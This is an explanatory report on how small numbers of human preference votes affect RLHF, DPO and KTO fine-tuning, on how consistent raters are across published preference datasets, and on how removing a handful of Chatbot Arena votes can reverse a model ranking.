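# Sensitivity of preference-based fine-tuning to small amounts of human feedback

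## How do people's judgements become changes in a model?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Pretraining alone does not make it a good assistant. Asked for the capital of France, a model with no other training may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train it further. Part of this training, called preference-based fine-tuning, uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

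This report calls each recorded judgement a vote and the person who casts it a rater, whether they are a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A vote stored in training data is a label. The prompts, answers and labels make up the preference data.

Sensitivity to small amounts of feedback involves three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is that a few votes can reverse a ranking of models. The second is that a few labels can change how a fine-tuned model behaves. The third is that many votes can push a model in a bad direction if they share a bias, even though no single vote matters much.

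### From a vote to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives a number of days and a line about cooling the rice quickly. Answer B gives the same number inside five paragraphs on food storage. A rater sees both answers and picks A.

Some interfaces allow a tie or offer a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced even eight-point ratings to a plain win or loss before training. The stored record then contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason. The rater here chose on brevity, but a rater who disliked B's tone could have produced the same record.

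To turn such records into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores, e is the constant 2.718…, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number z into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.405 gives 60%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

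The scores come from a reward model, usually a language model that developers have altered so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Write r_φ(x, y) for the score that a reward model with adjustable weights φ gives to answer y on prompt x. For one label, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model already puts A ahead of B by 0.405, it gives this vote a probability of 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. Had the rater picked B, the loss would have been 0.92. Training works out how each weight contributes to the loss and shifts the weights slightly to lower it, so that A's score rises relative to B's. Developers do this for the average loss over all the labels.

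### From scores to a changed model

So far the vote has changed only the reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model next writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this pattern. For this step, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, relying on the reward model's scores in place of human ratings.

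The standard objective has two parts:

maximise E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the language model, with weights θ, gives to answer y on prompt x. π_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. E is the average over prompts and over the answers the language model writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β is a positive number that sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

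Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution to this problem:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. It multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by e raised to the power of the score gap divided by β. For the rice question, with a gap of 0.405, the odds grow by half if β is 1. If β is 0.1 they grow nearly sixty-fold. A reward model that expects only 60% of raters to prefer the short answer can thus produce a language model that hardly ever writes the long one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction holds: a modest lean among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

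Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference. The loss for one label becomes

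loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

with every symbol as before. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. It falls only as the model makes A more likely relative to B than the reference did, with a stronger push where the model orders the pair wrongly. The rater's click now acts on the language model's weights with no intermediate judge.

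Both methods need pairs of answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for such ratings, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the two psychologists who modelled how people weigh gains and losses. It measures how much a rated answer's probability has changed from the reference model, then compares that change with a baseline, an estimate of how far the model has drifted on answers in general. Training pushes the answer above the baseline after a thumbs-up and below it after a thumbs-down. The effect flattens at both ends, so an answer already far from the baseline hardly changes the weights. This protects against some mistaken clicks but risks ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn from.

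Users rarely give thumbs-up and thumbs-down in equal numbers, and KTO compensates by weighting them differently. When there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each thumbs-up ten to fifteen times as heavily. In one test on a model with 7 billion parameters, they discarded 90% of the positive examples and gave each remaining one a weight of about 13, and the resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO. So a small number of approvals can be enough to train on, but each approval kept in that test, including any mistaken one, counted about thirteen times as much as it would have without the weighting.

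### Where the votes are combined

Aggregation means combining many votes into one ranking, reward or model update. Several raters seldom vote on the same prompt. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, because extra labels would have cost too much. The label on a typical pair therefore records one person's judgement.

If a reward model were fitted to a single vote alone, the best fit would be an infinite gap between the two answers' scores, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Two things limit the gap in practice. Developers stop training early, most commonly after a single pass through the data, according to Lambert. The weights that score the rice answers also score every other answer in the dataset.

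Raters' judgements are combined mostly through the weights that all prompts share. Suppose other raters have compared a short and a long answer about leftover soup, and about freezing bread, and some of them preferred the long one. Each label shifts the same weights, which also changes the scores for answers to similar prompts. The final score for a short answer about rice is therefore a compromise among all these labels, and labels on prompts that the model represents as similar to the rice prompt count for more. How much a label about soup affects the score for rice depends on what the model learned earlier, and no developer sets it.

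Generalising in this way means that votes on similar prompts can outweigh a careless click. When there are few similar prompts, there are fewer votes to outweigh it. A public leaderboard works differently, comparing the same models repeatedly and giving each one an overall score.

A dataset can also contain more labels than separate judgements. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, all from one person in one sitting. When the team shuffled these pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within one pass. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together stopped the overfitting.

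Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, even when several people vote on the same pair, the ideal DPO solution can favour the answer most of them rejected if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. Suppose six raters in ten prefer the short rice answer. With β at 0.1, the long answer stays ahead only if the reference model was nearly sixty times as likely to write it as the short one. With β at 0.5, a little over twice as likely is enough. KTO in its default setting moves the model towards the majority's answer in this situation. The theorem treats one prompt in isolation, so it shows that DPO can override the majority but not how often it does.

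### Few votes, few raters, few examples

A "small set" of feedback can mean few votes, few people, or few examples on one subject. InstructGPT shows how different these are.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on data from 33,000 prompts, though most comparisons had only one rater. Only about 40 contractors did the labelling, averaging about 800 prompts each, so one person's habits could recur hundreds of times in the data. To check whether this mattered, the researchers split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group they had not seen 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This drop is small, but the raters had all passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test gives little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices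 of people less like them.

The data covered subjects unevenly. Tasks that ask the model to extract information from a text made up 1.9% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, or a few hundred in all. Prompts with a false premise were also rare, and the finished model sometimes accepted the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it did so because it had seen too few examples. More than 96% of the data was in English, but the model could still follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. When a subject has few examples, the model's behaviour on it depends mostly on what it learned from other data.

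A dataset can be small in one of these ways without being small in the others. One enthusiast may cast ten thousand votes, and a dataset with a million labels from thousands of people may include only two about tenancy law. Some faults can also arise when the dataset isn't small in any of these ways. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, partly, its developers thought, because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows and the reward model had picked that up. More votes cast under the same instructions would only have reinforced the hedging.

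### Where human preference data is still in use

When RLHF began, human votes were the only workable source of this signal. There are now two other major sources. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution. Most of this work is in mathematics and coding, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). AI feedback applies to a wider range of tasks, because another model compares answers or grades an answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

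Human preferences are still used where correctness is not the goal or no program can test it. Lambert describes these cases as largely matters of style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, describing a growing reliance on RLHF because many realistic tasks lack a reliable checker. They have a reason to stress this need, since they are proposing a new RLHF method, but published training recipes do show that RLHF is in current use.

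NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models trained with verifiable rewards, but only Super, the larger of the two, also went through RLHF. The RLHF data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combined HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, with votes from visitors to the model-comparison site Arena and synthetic safety data. Its reward model is a large language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies this design on the grounds that such reward models generalise better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones and are harder to exploit. Human votes still influence training because the reward model learns to reproduce the recorded preferences.

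Human judgements can also reach a model indirectly, through a reward model that someone else trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF stage that used a publicly available reward model and took only the prompts, not the labels, from an older human preference dataset. Any human judgements behind that reward model, including their flaws, therefore influence the new language model even though its developers collected none for this stage.

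Much of this is due to price. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but systematically biased. He expects large operations to keep adding human data, and reports that leading companies see their human data as a competitive advantage.

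Developers disclose little about how they collect human feedback. Lambert calls the collection of preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline". As of late 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developers gathered it. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but whether the clicks train future models or only help to evaluate them varies by application. For most commercial models, outsiders do not know how many human labels were used, how many people supplied them, or how many cover any given subject.

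## Who supplies the judgements, and how consistent are they?

The first chatbots trained with RLHF learned from the judgements of a few dozen people. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that these raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so agreement evidently does not depend on careful screening.

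Anthropic's assistant of the same year relied on around 30 regular workers. Early in the project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's because it does not measure how often the workers agreed among themselves. It is also based on about 320 comparisons that the team suspected were a poor sample.

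Public datasets have since drawn on far more people. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters, all in the United States. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. The dataset keeps three votes for each of its 40,476 comparisons, or about 19 votes per rater, compared with about 800 prompts for each of InstructGPT's contractors.

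Using many raters reduces the influence of any one person's habits, but not of habits that raters pick up from the company managing them. In HelpSteer3, raters working through Scale AI tended to express strong preferences. Those working through Translated, which handled the non-English material, more often rated an answer as only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies may have trained raters differently, though easier prompts could also explain the gap.

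### What an agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate of 72.6% has at least two quite different explanations. Suppose first that every pair has one right answer and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this agreement rate to 0.726 gives a p of about 0.84, so roughly one vote in six is a mistake. But two raters picked at random would also agree about 73% of the time if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other. The Bradley-Terry model puts the answers about 1.6 points apart in both cases, so it does not distinguish rater errors from the real preferences of a sixth of the population.

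Many datasets report Cohen's kappa (κ) instead, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The HelpSteer teams used a weighted version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

Published agreement values depend a good deal on which annotations the developers discarded. When Wang and colleagues began collecting HelpSteer2, κ for helpfulness scores was 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest scores when up to five people had rated an answer, and removed raters who seemed untrustworthy or often disagreed with the rest. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed widely, which raised κ to 0.791 but left only about half of all the annotations.

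HelpSteer3's κ of 0.890 comes from similar filtering. Raters use a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If five raters give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the procedure keeps the last three votes, drops the two that clearly favoured the first answer, and records that the second is better. If even the three closest votes are far apart, it deletes the whole comparison because, according to Wang and colleagues, the task may have been too subjective or the raters may have missed something. Deletion makes sense mainly when raters missed something, and it also leaves the reward model with fewer votes on the questions that divide people.

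### Why raters disagree with each other

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual votes to study what such filtering removes. One of their two datasets, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. The raters chose an answer or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs diverged.

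In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs diverged when the discarded annotations were restored and each rater's preference was inferred from the scores given to the two answers. This figure and the one for MultiPref include pairs on which one rater strongly preferred one answer and another slightly preferred the other. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The κ values were 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the published ones. Part of the difference for HelpSteer2 arises because the published values compare scores for single answers, while these compare preferences between answers.

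The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
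| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

As in the rice example, raters disagree most often because some want a short answer and others a long one. In one MultiPref pair, the two replies to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not error. The evidence is indirect, since they inferred the causes from the text of the answers. When three of them labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the reasons (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). No one asked the raters to judge the same pair again, so some of them may have chosen differently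 on another day.

Training a reward model on combined scores does little to preserve disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when the raters had agreed, and by 1.34 points when they had held significant preferences in opposite directions. Training a language model on those rewards would push it to favour one answer almost as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

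### When raters disagree with themselves

Asking a person the same question twice shows whether they have a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for settled preferences before deciding how to combine votes. They build on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many survey respondents gave nearly unrelated answers to the same question months apart. Converse concluded that these respondents had no real opinion and were answering because someone had asked.

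The team reanalysed two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and score the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. PluriHarms is a benchmark of harm judgements and contains no model answers, so it is less like preference data than PRISM is.

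Ghafouri and colleagues used a language tool to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. When they calculated the rate for each rater separately, the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They take this as a sign that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few careless people.

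These rates are less reliable than they look. An appendix to the same paper reports a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper does not reconcile this with the 19.9%, and the median of 56.4% fits the larger pool better. The PluriHarms rate is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings were people correctly scoring the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

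The three remaining pairs of prompts, which asked for the same thing in different words, are a cleaner test of consistency. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, equivalence is a matter of judgement, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Raters as a group scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, which suggests that many saw a real difference between the two requests.

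### The 44 repeated ratings

The closest look at instability comes from 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and answer from the same model. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases), where the rater seems to have had no preference at all. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a plain "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
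- Constructed preferences (14 cases), where the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- Measurement artifacts (4 cases), where the rater misread the task or paid no attention. A model that merely repeated the user's words received 47 and 1.
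- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case). The rater gave 63 and 85 to a model that agreed with a political statement about insurrection.

The researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of 44 cases and does not show how common non-attitudes are among all votes. They report that every inconsistency on greetings and similar small talk was a non-attitude, while political and moral questions mostly produced constructed preferences. But they assigned the types partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the pattern partly results from the method.

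Some of the cases may also have more ordinary explanations. The repeated ratings were matched on the prompt, the answer and the model, but not on the earlier conversation, and a polite reply to thanks may deserve a lower score after bad advice. From the second turn onwards, PRISM showed people two samples from the same model, so some of the repeated ratings may come from a single screen, where a rater who saw the same text twice perhaps moved the sliders apart slightly. Kirk and colleagues warn that a slider adds noise within each person's ratings because it is more demanding than choosing a winner. A rater whose scores drift by 20 points might still pick the same answer every time in a direct comparison, which is the form most preference data takes.

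### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

The most consequential claim in *Position* is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. It rests on another measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers then calculated, for each rater and theme,

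inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

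If unstable ratings lean in one direction, collecting more of them will not remove the lean. Suppose that individual ratings scatter by 20 points around their average and that the average is 5 points too low. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, from about 9 points with five raters to 2 points with a hundred, but the 5-point lean remains. Many votes with a shared bias can therefore mislead a model even when each vote has little effect alone.

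The 18.6% figure seems to overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above the midpoint. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% almost certainly comes from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore seems to reverse about one verdict in nine.

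Even the smaller figure may have little to do with unstable opinions. Li and colleagues built their benchmark by having a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, from harmless to plainly harmful, and selecting from the results. A rater who gives 10 to a mild privacy question and 90 to a serious one may be judging well, yet will look less consistent than someone who gives 85 and 95. The ratio corrects for raters who spread their scores widely on every subject, but not for a strict rater who gives nearly top marks to everything on the most serious themes and low marks elsewhere. Such raters would have low ratios and high average scores, and could produce the observed correlation even if everyone's opinions were stable.

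Li and colleagues also favoured borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle of their harm scale, and a few votes can tip the majority on those. Counting only a random half of the raters might also reverse some verdicts, but the analysis does not include that control. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. Their result shows that the choice of which raters to count can change the verdict on contested prompts, but not that the remaining raters are right.

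### Inattention and better noise models

Inattention could explain the raters' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and subject in a way that random carelessness would not. They give no figures for the first point, and the second relies on the small samples described above. Inattention remains a good explanation for some of their own examples, such as the greeting "Hi there!", which a bored rater would score without thinking. PRISM's raters spent 70 minutes on the task on average, so most repeated ratings were probably minutes apart, and few people would change their opinion of a greeting in that time.

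Screening out any careless minority would be hard, because age, education, politics and personality measures explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. The ratio also varied more between themes than between people. This may be because some themes make almost everyone's opinions unstable, or only because the prompts on those themes covered a wider range of harm.

A more technical objection is that better statistics could correct for these problems, since extensions of the Bradley-Terry model can estimate how reliable each rater is and how hard each item is, then discount votes accordingly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that a single measure of noise would mix up cases that need different treatment. A vote from someone with no opinion contains nothing to recover, while one that depends on the wording still contains information about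 how the person reacts to that wording. They add that standard noise models do poorly with errors that are biased in one direction.

That last argument is weaker than the first, because a model can include a term for each rater's general leniency as long as raters have judged some of the same items. The data is the greater obstacle, because with only one vote per pair, as for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, no statistical model can show whether a surprising vote was a slip, a passing impression or a firm preference.

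### Error, unstable opinion and difference in values

An error is a vote that the rater would change after checking more carefully. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Fact-checking the answers would have exposed this, but asking the workers again might not have, since someone who never clicks on links will make the same mistake twice. More time and clearer instructions reduce errors, as do several votes per item, provided that the raters' mistakes are independent.

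Unstable opinions show up when the same person answers a repeated or reworded question differently. Collecting more votes averages out this variation if it is random, but not if the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting votes that appear to reflect no opinion. For views formed on the spot, they suggest asking about one quality at a time, such as accuracy, instead of overall merit.

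People whose values differ hold to their own judgements and still disagree, and PluriHarms offers some evidence of this. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. Given the group's average ratings instead, it was off by about 25. Each person's judgements are therefore partly stable, even if some of that stability is only a habit of using high or low numbers. Personal traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained just 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, so balancing a rater pool by demographic group would capture little of that variation. Treating these differences as noise would erase a minority's view, so the rule for combining preferences needs to be chosen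 deliberately.

Raters who appear to differ in values sometimes only interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will vote consistently, so repeating the question will not reveal the misunderstanding. The remedy is to rewrite the question or ask the raters how they read it.

Developers seldom collect the data needed to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset called Community Alignment in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This shows how widely people differ on a question, but checking whether each person would give the same answer later requires asking them again.

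## How few votes can reverse a ranking of models?

A public leaderboard is the simplest setting for measuring the effect of one vote, because votes there change only the models' scores, not the models themselves. On the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site chooses the pair and reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Arena then combines the votes into one Bradley-Terry score per model.

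Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two votes from a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to put a different model in first place. They tested the worst case by removing the votes whose absence changes the result most, rather than votes picked at random.

### How the removal test works

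Testing every possible deletion is impractical because there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms That Rank the Latest LLMs Can Be Unreliable* (2026). Huang and colleagues instead adapted a shortcut for checking results in economics, which Broderick, Giordano and Meager introduced in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). One of the 2020 paper's examples was a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, though the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Removing a single household changed the estimated loss to a small gain.

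For a leaderboard, the test has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry score to every model, using all the votes. As on Chatbot Arena, a win counts twice and a tie counts as one win and one loss.
2. Take two models, such as those in first and second place, and estimate how much the gap between their scores would change if each vote disappeared. This is the vote's influence on the gap.
3. Sort the votes by influence and remove the ones that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data. These votes may involve any models, not only the two in question.
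4. Fit all the scores again on the remaining votes and see whether the order has changed.

The researchers test whether the top five would change by comparing each model in it with each model outside it, starting with the closest pair. They stop as soon as one pair changes places.

The second step uses a shortcut. Each vote starts with a weight of 1, and deleting it reduces the weight to 0. The researchers calculate how fast the gap changes as a vote's weight begins to fall, assume that rate holds all the way to 0, and add up the results for several votes. This first-order approximation requires only one fit to the original data. A complete check of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

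The method uses an approximation only to choose which votes to remove. It then recalculates the scores exactly without those votes, so any reversal it reports is certain. Anyone with the data can check the result by deleting the same votes and repeating the calculation. In all nine datasets that Huang and colleagues examined, removing the chosen votes changed which model ranked first.

A pass is less certain, because the search may have missed a set of votes that would have reversed the ranking. The approximation estimates each vote's influence with all the others still present. Suppose two unusual votes both help to keep a model in first place. Removing one increases the other's influence, so removing both can have a larger effect than the two estimates combined. Statisticians call this masking. For the same reason, each number of removals that Huang and colleagues report is enough to reverse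 a ranking, but may not be the smallest that would.

### Why upsets weigh most

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, give the first-order estimate in a form that shows which votes matter. When one vote disappears,

change in the scores ≈ −(y − p) · H⁻¹x

Here y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, p is its chance of winning according to the fitted scores, and x records which two models met. The difference y − p is the residual, the part of the result that the scores did not predict. H is the curvature of the total loss, which measures how strongly all the votes together constrain the scores. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is large where there is little information about the models being compared, so a vote on a rarely seen model moves the scores further.

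Suppose model A leads model C by 2 score units, which gives A an 88% chance of winning. The residual is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 if A wins and 0 − 0.88 = −0.88 if A loses. The rest of the formula is the same in both cases, so a loss affects the scores about 7.4 times as much as a win. This ratio equals e raised to the power of the lead, so with a lead of 3 units it would be about 20.

In 100 votes between A and C, A should win about 88 and lose about 12. The fitted scores balance the two groups: 88 × 0.12 = 12 × 0.88. Each loss therefore has to offset about seven wins. This weighting is not a defect in the Bradley-Terry model, but it gives a mistaken click in favour of the weaker model as much weight as a real upset.

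Huang and colleagues print one version of the formula with an extra factor of p(1 − p), which does not follow from their own general derivation. The factor is the same for a win and a loss between the same two models, so the ratio is 7.4 with or without it. An error in the formula could make the search miss smaller sets of votes, but it could not produce a false reversal, because the exact refit would expose the mistake.

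Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena changed which model ranked first. The top two models were preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and in both votes the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna-13B and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One user had asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV.

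The two votes may have been mistakes. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer in both cases. Vicuna's answer broke off before the end, and StripedHyena's list consisted largely of general AI projects with little connection to C++. But GPT-5.1's judgment is weak evidence of what the two users wanted. GPT-4's Python answer was much longer than Vicuna's, and length is the most common reason raters disagree. Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the users may have clicked on the wrong answer, paid no attention or not known which was better.

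Influential votes can look like reasonable choices between similar answers. In the first version of their study, Huang and colleagues inspected five votes that together kept one model in fifth place. All five were wins over a GPT-4 preview, and the answers were similar in content and style. When asked whether a transformer can be given custom embeddings, both models began with almost the same sentence. The Bradley-Terry model uses only which model won and which lost, so a slight preference between two good answers counts as much as a decisive win on a hard problem.

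### How the leaderboards compare

Huang and colleagues ran the test on five kinds of model leaderboard and, for comparison, on basketball and tennis results. For two of the leaderboards, they also had datasets judged by language models. The table lists how many removals they found were enough to change first place.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or matches removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
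| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
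| ATP tennis | None (match results) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. Only MT-bench and the tennis data pass. Small datasets pass this rule more easily, because 1% is only two matches in the tennis data but 574 votes in the Chatbot Arena data.

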